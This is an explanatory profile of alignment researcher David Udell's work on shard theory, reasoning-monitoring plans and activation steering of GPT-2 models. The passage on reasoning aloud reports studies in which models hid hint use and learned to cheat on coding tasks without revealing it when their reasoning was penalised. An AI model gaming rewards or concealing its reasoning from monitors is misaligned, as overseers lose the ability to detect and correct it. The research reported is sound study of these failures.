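# David Udell's alignment research, from SERI MATS and Team Shard onward

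## Udell's career in the public record

David Udell is an AI alignment researcher who publishes mainly on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend them to. Udell came to the field from a PhD programme in philosophy and began working on alignment full time in late 2022, supported by personal grants. That year he wrote the first overview of shard theory, a research programme on how training rewards shape the values a learning system ends up with. In 2023 he co-wrote work on steering neural networks by editing their internal numbers while they run. He then turned to sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that researchers train in the hope of turning those numbers into concepts a person can read.

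Udell is not one of the field's well-known names, and he is of interest mostly for his joint work of 2023. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, credits the group behind that work with introducing the "now-staple technique" of steering vectors. LessWrong's readers, who vote posts up and down, also seem to value the joint work most. Among his posts on the site as of October 2025, the one on steering the language model GPT-2-XL had 439 points, a companion post on a maze-solving network had 334, and the shard theory overview had 167. His best-received solo post on interpretability had 53. But votes measure interest rather than correctness, and the low-scoring posts are the ones in which he checked whether a fashionable tool could do the job he wanted it for.

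### Some machine-learning terms

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve by some measure. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions, the environment returns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. The trained network's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes is called a policy.

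A language model is a network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Udell's experiments use versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Both the small version, with about 124 million weights, and the largest, GPT-2-XL, with about 1.5 billion, are tiny by present standards.

Networks do their calculating in stages, called layers, and the numbers that a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations differ for each input. In a transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and nearly all later language models, each token has a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. This is the residual stream. If $x_l$ is the list on arrival at layer $l$, and $f_l$ is whatever that layer computes, then

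$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l).$$

The list has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers in GPT-2-small, compared with 1,600 entries and 48 layers in GPT-2-XL. Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so a vector added partway through stays in the sum that later layers read. Udell's work on steering language models and his later attempts to explain them both depend on this.

### From philosophy to SERI MATS

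One of his earliest alignment posts, from early 2022, is a paper he wrote during his PhD programme, with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as mentor. He said he wrote it to learn the field and move into it. It is about iterated amplification and distillation, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others. Engineers would train a model to imitate a careful human researcher, let that researcher delegate questions to many copies of the model, train a new model to imitate the whole group, and repeat. In the ideal limit, this gives a vast hierarchy of copies of one person, each able to consult the others.

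Udell worried about questions that would derail the person reading them and then spread through the hierarchy. He proposed keeping to ordinary human lines of thought, limiting how much text passes between copies, and having the copies decline political and decision-theoretic questions. Commenters thought he was overselling these fixes. One of them raised a deeper problem. If the researcher knows that answering "42" will save the world, she will say "42" when someone asks her for the capital of France, and so will a faithful imitation of her. The system then fails at its task because it shares her values.

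Udell replied that a meek research assistant would be enough for a first generation of AI. But he added that he had come to think the whole scheme assumes somebody already has a good way to make training produce the intended goals, such as very powerful tools for inspecting a model. Shard theory is an attempt to explain how training produces goals, and his later interpretability work is an attempt to develop such tools.

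In the summer of 2022, Udell joined SERI MATS, now simply MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors for several weeks of supervised research. The program was young and small. That June, the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that supported many independent researchers at the time, gave it $316,000 for an eight-week round. The fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists seven mentors from that period, including John Wentworth but not Alex Turner, whom people now associate with Team Shard.

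"Team Shard" has meant two different things. In summer 2022 it was a loose research collective in Berkeley, formally under Wentworth, an independent researcher best known for studying which concepts different minds would converge on. Its core within SERI MATS was Udell, Michael Einhorn and Quintin Pope, who had formulated shard theory with Turner. Udell jokingly declined to count the wider circle around them. He published the overview of shard theory on 11 August 2022 and two more posts on the subject within a month.

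In October the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $100,000 for a year of full-time work. Bergal and colleagues record the grant's purpose as "alignment distillation and conceptual research with Team Shard after SERI MATS". Distillation means explaining other people's research clearly, a fair description of what he had been doing.

### Textbooks in public

Over the following winter Udell worked through mathematics textbooks, posting reviews of Paul Halmos's *Naive Set Theory* on 22 December 2022, Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* on 2 January 2023 and E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* on 16 February. Halmos wrote a short, informal introduction to set theory, the language that the rest of mathematics uses. Axler teaches linear algebra through vector spaces and the maps between them, and leaves determinants until late in the book. Jaynes, who has a devoted following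 on LessWrong, treats probability as an extension of logic for reasoning with incomplete information.

In *All of David Udell's Comments + Replies*, Udell recalls two moments of growing up mathematically. The first was seeing that an equation is a claim like any other, true or false, in which the equals sign means "is". The second was getting to know the objects those claims are about, after a period when he had to look up what a real number was. He also copied out passages, with page numbers, from Jaynes and from Charles Pugh's *Real Mathematical Analysis*.

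This is a beginner's record, and he was open about that. It was also useful preparation, because working with activations requires linear algebra. About ten weeks after the Axler review, he co-authored a post about changing a network's behaviour by adding and subtracting vectors.

### Working with Turner's team

The post on the maze-solving network appeared on 11 March 2023, and the one on GPT-2-XL followed on 13 May. A short post on 6 September announced the paper version, which introduced the name ActAdd, for activation addition.

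- **Alex Turner** had already proved theorems about when AI systems would tend to seek power, and he led the team. He joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist in 2023; MATS's *Team Shard* page now lists him as an independent researcher.
- **Ulisse Mini** worked on both the maze and the language-model experiments.
- **Lisa Thiergart** was a trainee in the third round of MATS. Turner and Cloud report that she went on to be a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and is now a senior director at the SL5 Task Force, which works on securing AI against the most capable state attackers.
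- **Monte MacDiarmid** shared a $40,000 grant with Thiergart to turn the team's blog posts into academic papers, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's next payout report.

By this time Turner was mentoring his own group of trainees in MATS, called a stream, and it took the name Team Shard. The earliest output MATS lists for it is the maze work, from the third round. The stream has continued since, with Alex Cloud, a former trainee, as co-mentor from the seventh round. Its later projects are mostly about training methods, such as making a model reliably forget something, but it still offers newcomers a project on giving shard theory a firmer mathematical basis.

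There is no public record that Udell was formally in Turner's stream. Turner and Cloud leave him out when they name former trainees, but this is weak evidence because they name only a handful of people with notable later jobs. The grants are more informative. Udell's stipend from October 2022 was for work with Team Shard after SERI MATS, and it ran through the months in which the maze and GPT-2-XL posts came out. In March 2023 the same fund gave Turner a separate $115,411 for the steering project, which covered payments to five team members whom Bergal and colleagues do not name. Udell may have been one of them. He was most likely a graduate of the 2022 programme who had his own funding and worked alongside Turner's trainees but was not one himself.

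Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Turner's grants for the fund, wrote in the same report that he was not very excited about shard theory, which the team had started from. He liked the steering work better, calling it an "obvious thing to try that could maybe help" and saying he wanted to see much more work of that kind. He backed Turner anyway because Turner kept getting more out of unpromising directions than Habryka had expected.

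### On his own, and SPAR

Udell then moved away from the team. On 23 September 2023, less than three weeks after the ActAdd announcement, he published a long solo post on sparse autoencoders and how they might serve both interpretation and steering. In December the Long-Term Future Fund gave him another $80,000, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a one-year stipend and compute budget for full-time technical alignment research. The fund accepted about 19% of applications in the period that covered his second grant, down from about 37% in the period that covered his first. It also announced that it would set a higher bar for future interpretability projects because other funders and employers had begun supporting such work.

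Udell's main published result of 2024 was a solo post on 9 July tracing cause and effect through GPT-2-small's residual stream. His next article, a two-minute piece called "Why Can't We Hypothesize After the Fact?", came out on 26 February 2025.

The title points to a real puzzle for anyone who learned probability from Jaynes. Scientists learn not to look at their data first and then present a hypothesis that fits as though they had predicted it. Yet Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, has no place for dates:

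$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

How strongly data $D$ support hypothesis $H$ depends on how probable $H$ was to begin with and how strongly it predicts $D$. It doesn't matter when anyone thought of $H$.

In his comments, Udell had also raised the related problem of filtered evidence. He wrote that if you go looking for an argument for a claim and easily find a strong one, there may well be equally strong arguments against it. He added that an article is no evidence at all if someone could just as easily have written an equally good one for the opposite conclusion. On this view, how an argument was found is part of the evidence. He thought academic philosophers, his former colleagues, were good at judging single arguments but poor at allowing for how people find them.

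Udell's last known research post, published on 22 July 2025, reports a project from the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a part-time, remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three-month projects. The aim was to explain individual GPT-2-small predictions with sparse autoencoders, and the result was negative. Udell called it a project "from a while back". Since it builds on his July 2024 post, the work probably dates from the second half of that year or soon after.

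Udell was probably the SPAR project's mentor. In SPAR, mentors offer projects and trainees apply to join them. In the joint post, Udell writes in the first person that this project grew out of his complaint that researchers were refining sparse autoencoders but hardly using them to explain anything. He gives himself no title in the post, so his role as mentor is an inference.

As of October 2025 he had published nothing newer on LessWrong, and no public source ties him to a later job or affiliation.

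## The account of shard theory and the 2022 research plan

Shard theory concerns how reward changes the system that receives it. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope thought that reward strengthens whatever computations were running when it arrived, so a network trained with reward ends up pursuing an assortment of things that used to accompany reward. This differs from the common assumption that the network will come to want reward itself. Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), applies Turner and Pope's idea to both machines and people, because he treats the human brain as a reinforcement learner too.

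### From a lollipop to a set of values

Udell's running example is a baby. In his account, genes hardwire a simple reward circuit in the inner part of the brain, while the neocortex, the outer part that does most of the learning, starts out random. The baby flails until a lollipop happens to land on his tongue. The sugar activates the reward circuit, which strengthens whatever the neocortex was just doing.

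The circuit can't identify which computation led to the sugar. Udell suggests that it follows some crude rule, such as strengthening everything that ran in the last 30 seconds except what was already running before that. This also strengthens many useless twitches, but they don't reliably bring the baby more sugar, so they fade or survive as tics. A computation that makes him reach for bright red discs brings more sugar, and each success strengthens it further.

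Computations can also link up. If crying brings a lollipop within reach, the reward that follows strengthens both the crying and the reaching. Udell calls the simple reaching computation a subshard. A typical shard is a chain of many subshards that switches on in certain situations and steers behaviour. It can respond only to things the network already represents, so a baby who can't tell a lollipop from anything else can't have a lollipop shard.

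Udell predicted that a simple learner would come to value many proxies for reward, because the crude rule strengthens everything that helped. A proxy is something that often accompanies reward during training but isn't the reward, like the red disc. Rival accounts predicted that the learner would come to value a single proxy, or reward itself. Udell returned to the comparison between children and AI systems that September, in a short post called *Framing AI Childhoods*.

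As the child grows up, his shards draw on a richer picture of the world, and the larger ones can plan. Udell then models them as parties negotiating over a single body. His example is someone who turns down a top law school for fear that it will make him more selfish, even though the money would serve his other goals. Udell argues that attending would strongly reinforce the selfish shard, so the person's other shards steer him away from the school while they still have a veto. He gives the same explanation for why most people avoid heroin despite knowing how rewarding it would be. When the negotiation goes badly, a drinker may carefully avoid bars but binge once something reminds him of alcohol.

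Udell also offers an explanation for moral philosophy. If each shard governs certain situations, all the shards would benefit from a common rule that gives each one the outcome it favors in its own situations. Nothing settles what the rule implies in other situations. This process looks much like testing a moral theory against intuitions about particular cases.

Udell thought shard theory was compatible with the standard picture of a rational agent, who ranks every possible world with a utility function and aims for the best. No brain could store such a ranking, but a few shards, each representing one term in the utility function, could be a compressed version of it. The better the shards negotiate, the more the person behaves like a utility maximiser.

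### The case for partial success

Udell concluded that people could do well even if an AI only partly shared their values. If training gave an AI some shards that favour human welfare, among many others that people would find alien, the human-friendly shards would bargain for what people care about as the AI got smarter. Even a small share of everything a powerful AI could reach would be a great deal. On this view alignment comes in degrees, and learning more about how rewards produce values would raise the expected share. He was less hopeful about the theory as a whole, writing that it was "probably not going to pan out" because such attempts usually fail.

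A commenter, evidently the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, thought the post overlooked self-modification. People try to get rid of desires they dislike, such as a taste for junk food. An AI might do the same to make itself more coherent, and its concern for people might be among the desires it removes. Byrnes agreed that giving the AI a strong preference against this was worth looking into, but he saw no cause for general optimism until somebody had a plan for doing so. Another reader found the worry natural, and expected to use such a power themselves to sharpen a few big ambitions and discard the rest.

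Udell was also asked what would stop the alien shards from extinguishing the human-friendly ones. "Nothing except those shards fighting for their own interests," he replied. He pointed out that people keep many competing values and would be careful about letting anything rewrite them. This is weak support, since people can't edit their own brains and may keep their competing values only because they have no good way to remove them.

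Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a related problem when he criticised one of Turner's training plans. He argued that what an agent values after reflection depends heavily on how it resolves its internal conflicts, and that the strongest value may not prevail. For example, someone may greatly enjoy mocking an opposing group and feel only faint unease about it, but after reflection the unease may survive instead of the enjoyment. If Soares is right, the strength of a human-friendly shard at the end of training is a poor predictor of the share it will eventually get.

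A shard could also lose everything without anyone deciding to erase it. Lawrence Chan (2022), in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, gives a toy model in which each shard $i$ has a strength $z_i$, and the agent follows it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A shard that can plan steers the agent away from situations that would reinforce competing shards. Its own strength keeps growing while theirs stays the same, and the probability that the agent follows them falls toward zero. Udell's partial success therefore seems to need human-friendly shards that can plan, because a shard that only makes the AI kind to whoever is in front of it would lose its influence. Chan had no firm view on whether real shards would take over in this way or merge.

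He also doubted that so many proxies would survive. As an AI trains on more kinds of task, fewer things correlate with reward in all of them, and training should weed out the rest. He did not expect researchers to find it easy to choose an AI's values by choosing its rewards. Small transformers trained on the same data to do a simple kind of arithmetic seem to learn solutions that differ in their details depending on their random starting weights.

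### Other objections, and a gap Udell admitted

One commenter thought that the law school and heroin examples didn't support the bargaining story in particular. The examples do count against the idea that people simply pursue reward. But anyone who has goals, and can see that a choice would change them, has a reason to avoid that choice, however the goals are put together. Simple shards, for instance, might combine into a single planner without ever negotiating, because none of them can think strategically alone. This objection seems right, and Udell's reply didn't deal with the rival explanations. The commenter also complained that it makes no sense to write "if shard theory is true" about a research programme, and Udell agreed that the phrase was sloppy.

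Turner liked the overview but told Udell that it went a little too fast for new readers, and that parts of it were closer to "shard theory 201" than 101. He also defended the theory against the charge that it could explain anything. People obey cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, he wrote, because deferring to such people has benefited them before, and the theory predicts that they are unlikely to become especially deferential around chihuahuas. But almost any theory on which people learn from experience would predict the same.

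Udell was most bothered that his account doesn't predict wisdom. People seem to get better with age at noticing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment, but the hardwired reward circuit can't make use of their improved understanding. He wondered whether shards could influence what the brain practises as it learns to predict its own observations, and so strengthen or weaken one another. He called this idea underexplained and said that such confusions might well falsify the theory.

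A reader asked how this differed from the law school case, in which foresight is also enough to change what someone does. Udell answered that the law student only avoids a future reward, whereas here the values themselves seem to change through thought alone. He wasn't sure this happens, and said that perhaps he should deny that people can uproot their values just by sitting and reflecting.

### Minecraft, CoinRun and text adventures

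Stories about babies and law students couldn't settle these arguments, so the team wanted experiments. Udell (2022) described them in *Team Shard Status Report*, two days before the overview appeared.

Karolis Ramanauskas had already run a relevant experiment on an agent that OpenAI trained to play the building game Minecraft. At its best, the agent could make a diamond pickaxe in four minutes. Gathering wood and making simple tools are normally steps toward the pickaxe, so the agent's ordinary play didn't show whether it valued those steps or only the result. Ramanauskas gave it a full stack of diamonds at the start, and it still began punching trees to collect wood and making the basic tools.

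Udell counted this slightly in favour of shard theory and named two confounds. OpenAI had given the agent smaller rewards for the intermediate steps, so those steps were more than proxies. The agent was also unreliable enough that it might just have been making mistakes. Udell didn't mention that a diamond pickaxe requires wood for its handle and for the crafting table, so an agent with nothing but diamonds has to punch trees anyway. The agent's behaviour therefore supports the theory only where it made tools it didn't need.

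The team's own test would use CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent earns reward by reaching a coin. They had an agent that played it well, and they planned to put it in unfamiliar levels and watch what it pursued. It might pursue only the coin, a handful of proxies for getting the coin, or every proxy that had worked in training. Shard theory mostly predicted the last of these, and an agent that valued only the coin would have come very close to falsifying it. The team planned to measure what the agent valued by the detours it took. An agent that goes out of its way for either of two competing proxies, depending on which is closer, must value both to some degree.

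A reader asked about an existing result by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They had trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and when the coin was elsewhere, the agent still ran to that end instead of fetching it. According to the reply, the team hadn't considered this result enough while planning. The result is closer to the handful-of-proxies outcome than to the one the team was betting on.

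Another reader doubted that such agents could test the theory. Most machine-learning researchers already expect a simple network to follow rough rules of thumb. The disputed claim is that a network keeps its early proxies as goals even once it is smart enough to aim for something else, and agents that play Minecraft or CoinRun may be nowhere near that smart.

By then the team was switching to text adventures, in which the player reads a description and types a command. They hoped to learn more about a language model's values than they could about those of an agent in a platform game. They used TextWorld, Microsoft's software for generating such games, and tried to train GPT-J, an open model with about six billion weights, by rewarding it for playing well. GPT-2 wasn't capable enough and made up moves such as "I actually succeed in getting the gold out of the locked box". In late August the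 team was still trying to get the training to work.

Results for the predictions that would have best tested shard theory seem never to have been published. Udell's LessWrong posts up to July 2025 include none on CoinRun or text adventures.

### The bet on reasoning aloud

In *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*, published on 25 August 2022, Udell explained what the text adventures were for. Researchers would learn how training produces values and develop tools for reading a model's reasoning. They would use both to give a powerful language model a single chosen value, such as niceness or corrigibility (a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down). Then they would leave the rest of the alignment problem to researchers working with that model's help. Udell admitted that the first two steps contain almost all of the original problem.

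The tools relied on the model's own writing. The team wanted to train a model to write out its thinking before each decision, and then make sure that the decision depended on what it had written. They called this Guiding Externalized Monologues, or GEM.

John Wentworth, the team's mentor, was scathing about the plan. He adapted an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, that words are only a trace of the underlying thoughts. He argued that a powerful AI would think in a form that natural language can't compactly express, so its monologue wouldn't show people its values. He expected GEM to produce "a bunch of English kinda related to some values maybe". He also thought the team should start with toy models and study their internal representations, because behaviour alone isn't very informative.

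Udell called this a serious worry. He expected a lot of computation to stay hidden, and planned to look for it with other interpretability tools. But he thought the design of transformers would help. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of sequential steps before it must output a token. If researchers keep that number small and check the text for hidden codes, a long chain of reasoning has to pass through words that people can read. He doubted that researchers could learn much about larger systems from values formed in the tiny world of a toy model.

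Later evidence gives each of them some support. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning caught much more cheating on coding tasks than monitoring its actions, but that penalising the model for thoughts of cheating taught it to cheat without writing about it. The latter finding is a problem for GEM, which depended on training the monologue.

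### Corrigibility and consequentialism

Udell wanted to start with a single value because he saw it as a stopgap, with one impossible hurdle in place of many. In September 2022 he posted *Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility*, which presents Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky wrote the text, which also appeared on LessWrong as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, and it comes from a work of online fiction set in a world called dath ilan. The people of that world have decided against building a limited AI just in case they need one, since anyone who builds a bomb should expect it to go off, but they think it wise to work out the theory in advance.

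In *Consequentialists* (2023), Udell tried to explain another of Yudkowsky's ideas and wrote about why corrigibility is hard. He had noticed at the MATS office in London that even full-time alignment researchers disagreed about the idea. A consequentialist in this sense is an agent that steadily accumulates resources, whatever its morals.

The idea rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as though maximising a utility function. Critics reply that this is true of anything at all. Take a rock, and for each thing $b$ it might do at time $t$, define

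$$u_t(b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the rock did } b \text{ at time } t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rock maximises this function perfectly. Udell answered by giving weight to simple utility functions, and calling something an agent only if a simple one predicts its behaviour well. No simple utility function does this for the rock, since anybody can take away a hundred-dollar bill left on top of it.

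Udell thought that capable agents would be hard to control. Government staff who are experts at getting around every obstacle would probably get around an incompetent boss too, whereas a plodding office that follows its rulebook would obey. People who train a powerful AI may be in the position of that boss.

A commenter objected that a compact formula might predict everything a language model outputs and still reveal nothing about what the model wants, so simplicity isn't enough to identify agents. The same commenter doubted that gaining power correlates with all-round coherence, since top politicians don't seem especially coherent. Udell conceded that politicians counted against his model and said he had meant the government office only as an illustration.

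The post also touches on how a bundle of reflexes comes to act like a single agent, which the overview had left vague. Udell argued that animals with clashing reflexes waste energy, so evolution favours those whose reflexes work together. That explains why coherent agents would outcompete others, but not what happens inside a mind as it becomes coherent.

### Where shard theory stands

A LessWrong reviewer later made much the same complaint about shard theory in general. The reviewer thought its advocates were so determined to rebut the picture of a rational maximiser that they ignored the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards.

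Turner replied that he had written about this, but had got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. He felt he wasn't getting his intuitions across, and that people who didn't seem to understand the ideas were telling him that everyone already knew them. Theory also began to seem less important to him because he hadn't yet confirmed that real networks form several shards for different situations. So he decided to "just get results empirically", and he regards the maze-solving network of 2023 as evidence that real networks do form such shards.

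The worry about what happens when an AI reflects on its goals persists. In a later LessWrong discussion, *what should we think about shard theory*, one contributor calls the theory "dangerously incomplete". In the contributor's view, it describes fairly well how current language models make decisions but is a bad guide to more capable systems, which may become more coherent as they reflect.

The theory also needs a precise definition of a shard. In 2022 Chan knew of none, nor of any procedure for finding the shards in a given network, and he urged the team to produce a formalism, even a toy one. MATS still offers newcomers to Turner's stream a shard theory project aimed at producing one.

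## Steering networks by editing their activations

In early 2023, Turner's team wanted to study a network's goals by examining its internals, so they picked one that had visibly learned the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They had also trained the CoinRun agent that kept running to the end of the level. Turner's team described the maze network in a LessWrong post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (March 2023), and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) gave fuller measurements that October in a paper with the same title.

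### The maze-solving network

The network has 3.5 million weights. It takes in a picture of the whole maze and at each step moves the mouse one square or leaves it in place. It was trained on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, where the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right and reaching it earned a reward of 10. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

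The mouse's choice is partly predictable. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner fork, and used three distances to predict which way the mouse would go: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork seems to matter even after allowing for the number of steps, which is odd because walls make it a poor guide to the length of the trip. This fits shard theory's picture of goals that switch on in certain situations, which the team had hoped to find.

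About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. To make what they called a cheese vector, the team ran the network twice with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without, and took the difference between the activations $A$ at this point:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(\text{maze with cheese}) - A(\text{same maze without cheese}).$$

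They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations as the mouse moved through the maze. In a test on 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the fork. Adding the vector had no effect. The team also made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with an edited copy that had a path to the extreme top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. Applying both edits at once produced both effects.

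Subtracting the cheese vector often makes the mouse behave as it would if the cheese were removed from the picture. The behavior differs in a few mazes, so this description is only approximate. A cheese vector made in one maze also works in another, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, so the vector seems to represent cheese in a particular place.

The team looked at the channels and found 11 that had high values where the cheese was. They tested these channels in 200 mazes by replacing their values with those from a different maze. When the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11% of cases, so the channels also carry a little other information.

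The team could also redirect the mouse by changing a single number out of 32,768. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and the mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the shortest path to each target and calculated

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of making the correct move from square $s_i$. In 13-by-13 mazes, $P$ averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are less impressive than they sound because $P$ is a typical probability for each step. At 0.647 a step, the mouse has only about a 1% chance of walking straight to a target ten steps away. Targets near the usual route to the top-right corner were much easier to hit than the rest, and moving the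 actual cheese worked better than either edit. The network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

One LessWrong reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only record where the cheese is. The reader's interpretation seems more likely, because subtracting the cheese vector mostly works like hiding the cheese, and editing channel 55 works like moving it. Luring a real mouse into a corner with a picture of cheese changes what the mouse believes but not how much it wants cheese. The top-right vector may be closer to a goal, although the team made that one too by changing what the network sees.

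### Activation addition

The team then tried the same technique on a language model. The GPT-2-XL post described the method in May 2023, and *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) set it out as an algorithm that August. A user starts with two prompts, one with the desired quality and one with its opposite.

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
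2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream on arrival at a chosen layer $l$. Call the results $h_+^l$ and $h_-^l$.
3. Subtract one from the other and multiply the difference by a coefficient $c$, usually between 3 and 15.
4. Run the model on the user's own prompt, add the result to the residual stream at layer $l$, starting from the first token, and let the remaining layers run as normal.

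If $h_*^l$ is the residual stream for the user's prompt, the whole intervention is

$$h_*^l \leftarrow h_*^l + c\,(h_+^l - h_-^l).$$

In the team's main example, the two prompts are "Love" and "Hate", the layer is 6, the coefficient is +5, and the user's prompt is "I hate you because". Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued with "you're a coward". With the vector added, it continued with "you're a wonderful person", then wrote about wanting to be with the other person. The team adds the vector only at the prompt's opening tokens, so its effect has to pass through later layers to reach "because", the token from which the model predicts its next word.

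Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" didn't work, even with a coefficient of +10. This is probably because all of a model's activations share a large component unrelated to love, and subtracting "Hate" cancels it.

With a coefficient of +10 at layer 20, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector is nearly ten times as long as the activations it is added to, so it makes up about nine-tenths of the later layers' input at those tokens. GPT-2-XL still wrote coherent, angry text. The team also tried a random vector of the same length, which changed the output somewhat but left it about as coherent as before. The model seems to tolerate a lot of noise, and the steering seems to come from the vector's direction.

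Other vectors gave stranger results. One made from the prompt "Bush did 9/11 because" led the model to write that Barack Obama was born in "a secret CIA prison". Another, made from two sentences placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome and in France, led it to describe the tower's visitors flocking to the Vatican. The team picked the best of three attempts for examples like these, but they also reported failures. They spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French and didn't find one, although a reader later did. They also couldn't get the model to follow a conditional rule, such as writing a particular cry after every mention of a goose.

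A coefficient of +100 on a wedding vector broke the model's grammar, yet "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave readable text at +2,000. Part of the explanation is that GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so beyond some point a larger coefficient makes little difference, but this doesn't explain why the wedding vector failed. One reader blamed its prompts, "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Someone who says the second probably does talk about weddings constantly, so the difference between the two may not mean much.

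### Tests on GPT-2-XL

To find out whether steering damaged the model, the team used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(t_k)\right),$$

where $p(t_k)$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If steering halves the perplexity, the probability that the model gives to the actual next token has doubled, taking the geometric mean over the text.

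For the May post, the team had GPT-4 write essays about the wedding industry and the shipping industry. They compared two methods, adding a wedding vector at layer 16 with a coefficient of +1 and putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unmodified model's, so lower is better.

| | Wedding vector | The word "weddings" in front |
|---|---|---|
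| Sentences about weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The vector improved predictions of wedding text slightly more than the extra word did, and unlike the extra word, it didn't make unrelated text harder to predict. So adding a vector isn't equivalent to inserting a word. As the post acknowledged, this doesn't show that steering beats prompting, because nobody who wanted text about weddings would write such a poor prompt.

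The vector was also harmless only at certain layers and coefficients. Adding it before layer 9, or at layer 16 with a coefficient above about +3, made the model much worse at predicting the shipping essay. The team admitted that the vectors in some of their showpiece examples probably did damage the model.

The paper repeated the perplexity test on 300,000 web documents, half of which contained wedding words. The vector lowered perplexity more in documents with more wedding words and made little difference in unrelated ones. It made "bride" about five times as probable on average.

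Turner and colleagues then measured how often steering worked. They gave GPT-2-XL the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and generated 200 continuations for each of its 48 layers. Steering worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

To test for side effects, they used 29,774 fill-in-the-blank facts from the ConceptNet dataset, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", where the answer is "water". The wedding vector barely changed how often the right word was among the model's top guesses. This is good evidence that steering can leave a model's knowledge intact. But steering was strongest at layer 6, which is in the range where the May post reported damage to unrelated text, so it may not be possible to combine the strongest steering with the mildest side effects.

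### Larger models and the revised paper

Nearly all of the first version's evidence came from GPT-2, which the team thought too weak to test how steering affects reasoning. The later version, retitled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, adds two bigger models, Meta's OPT-6.7B and Llama-3-8B. It also compares ActAdd with other ways of controlling a model's text and adds two standard tasks, continuing prompts without toxic language and turning negative film reviews positive.

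Turner and colleagues used "Love" minus "Hate" for both tasks. Toxicity fell by 17% in OPT but only 5% in Llama 3. The share of continuations that a classifier judged positive rose by 21 percentage points in OPT and 25 in Llama 3. Fluency and relevance fell slightly in the toxicity test and more in the film-review test. In the revised paper, Turner and colleagues claim the best results to date on both tasks and argue that competing methods gain on the main measure by making the text less fluent and relevant.

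Their attempts to repeat the original examples were less encouraging. The wedding vector worked much as before in GPT-J, the model from Team Shard's text adventures. Of the five examples they printed from the 13-billion-weight version of the first Llama, the vectors for praise and love worked, while those for anger, for moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome and for not talking about people getting hurt failed. A pair of prompts that steers one model may therefore do nothing to another, and a user has to search again for the right prompts, layer and coefficient. The user also needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally give their customers.

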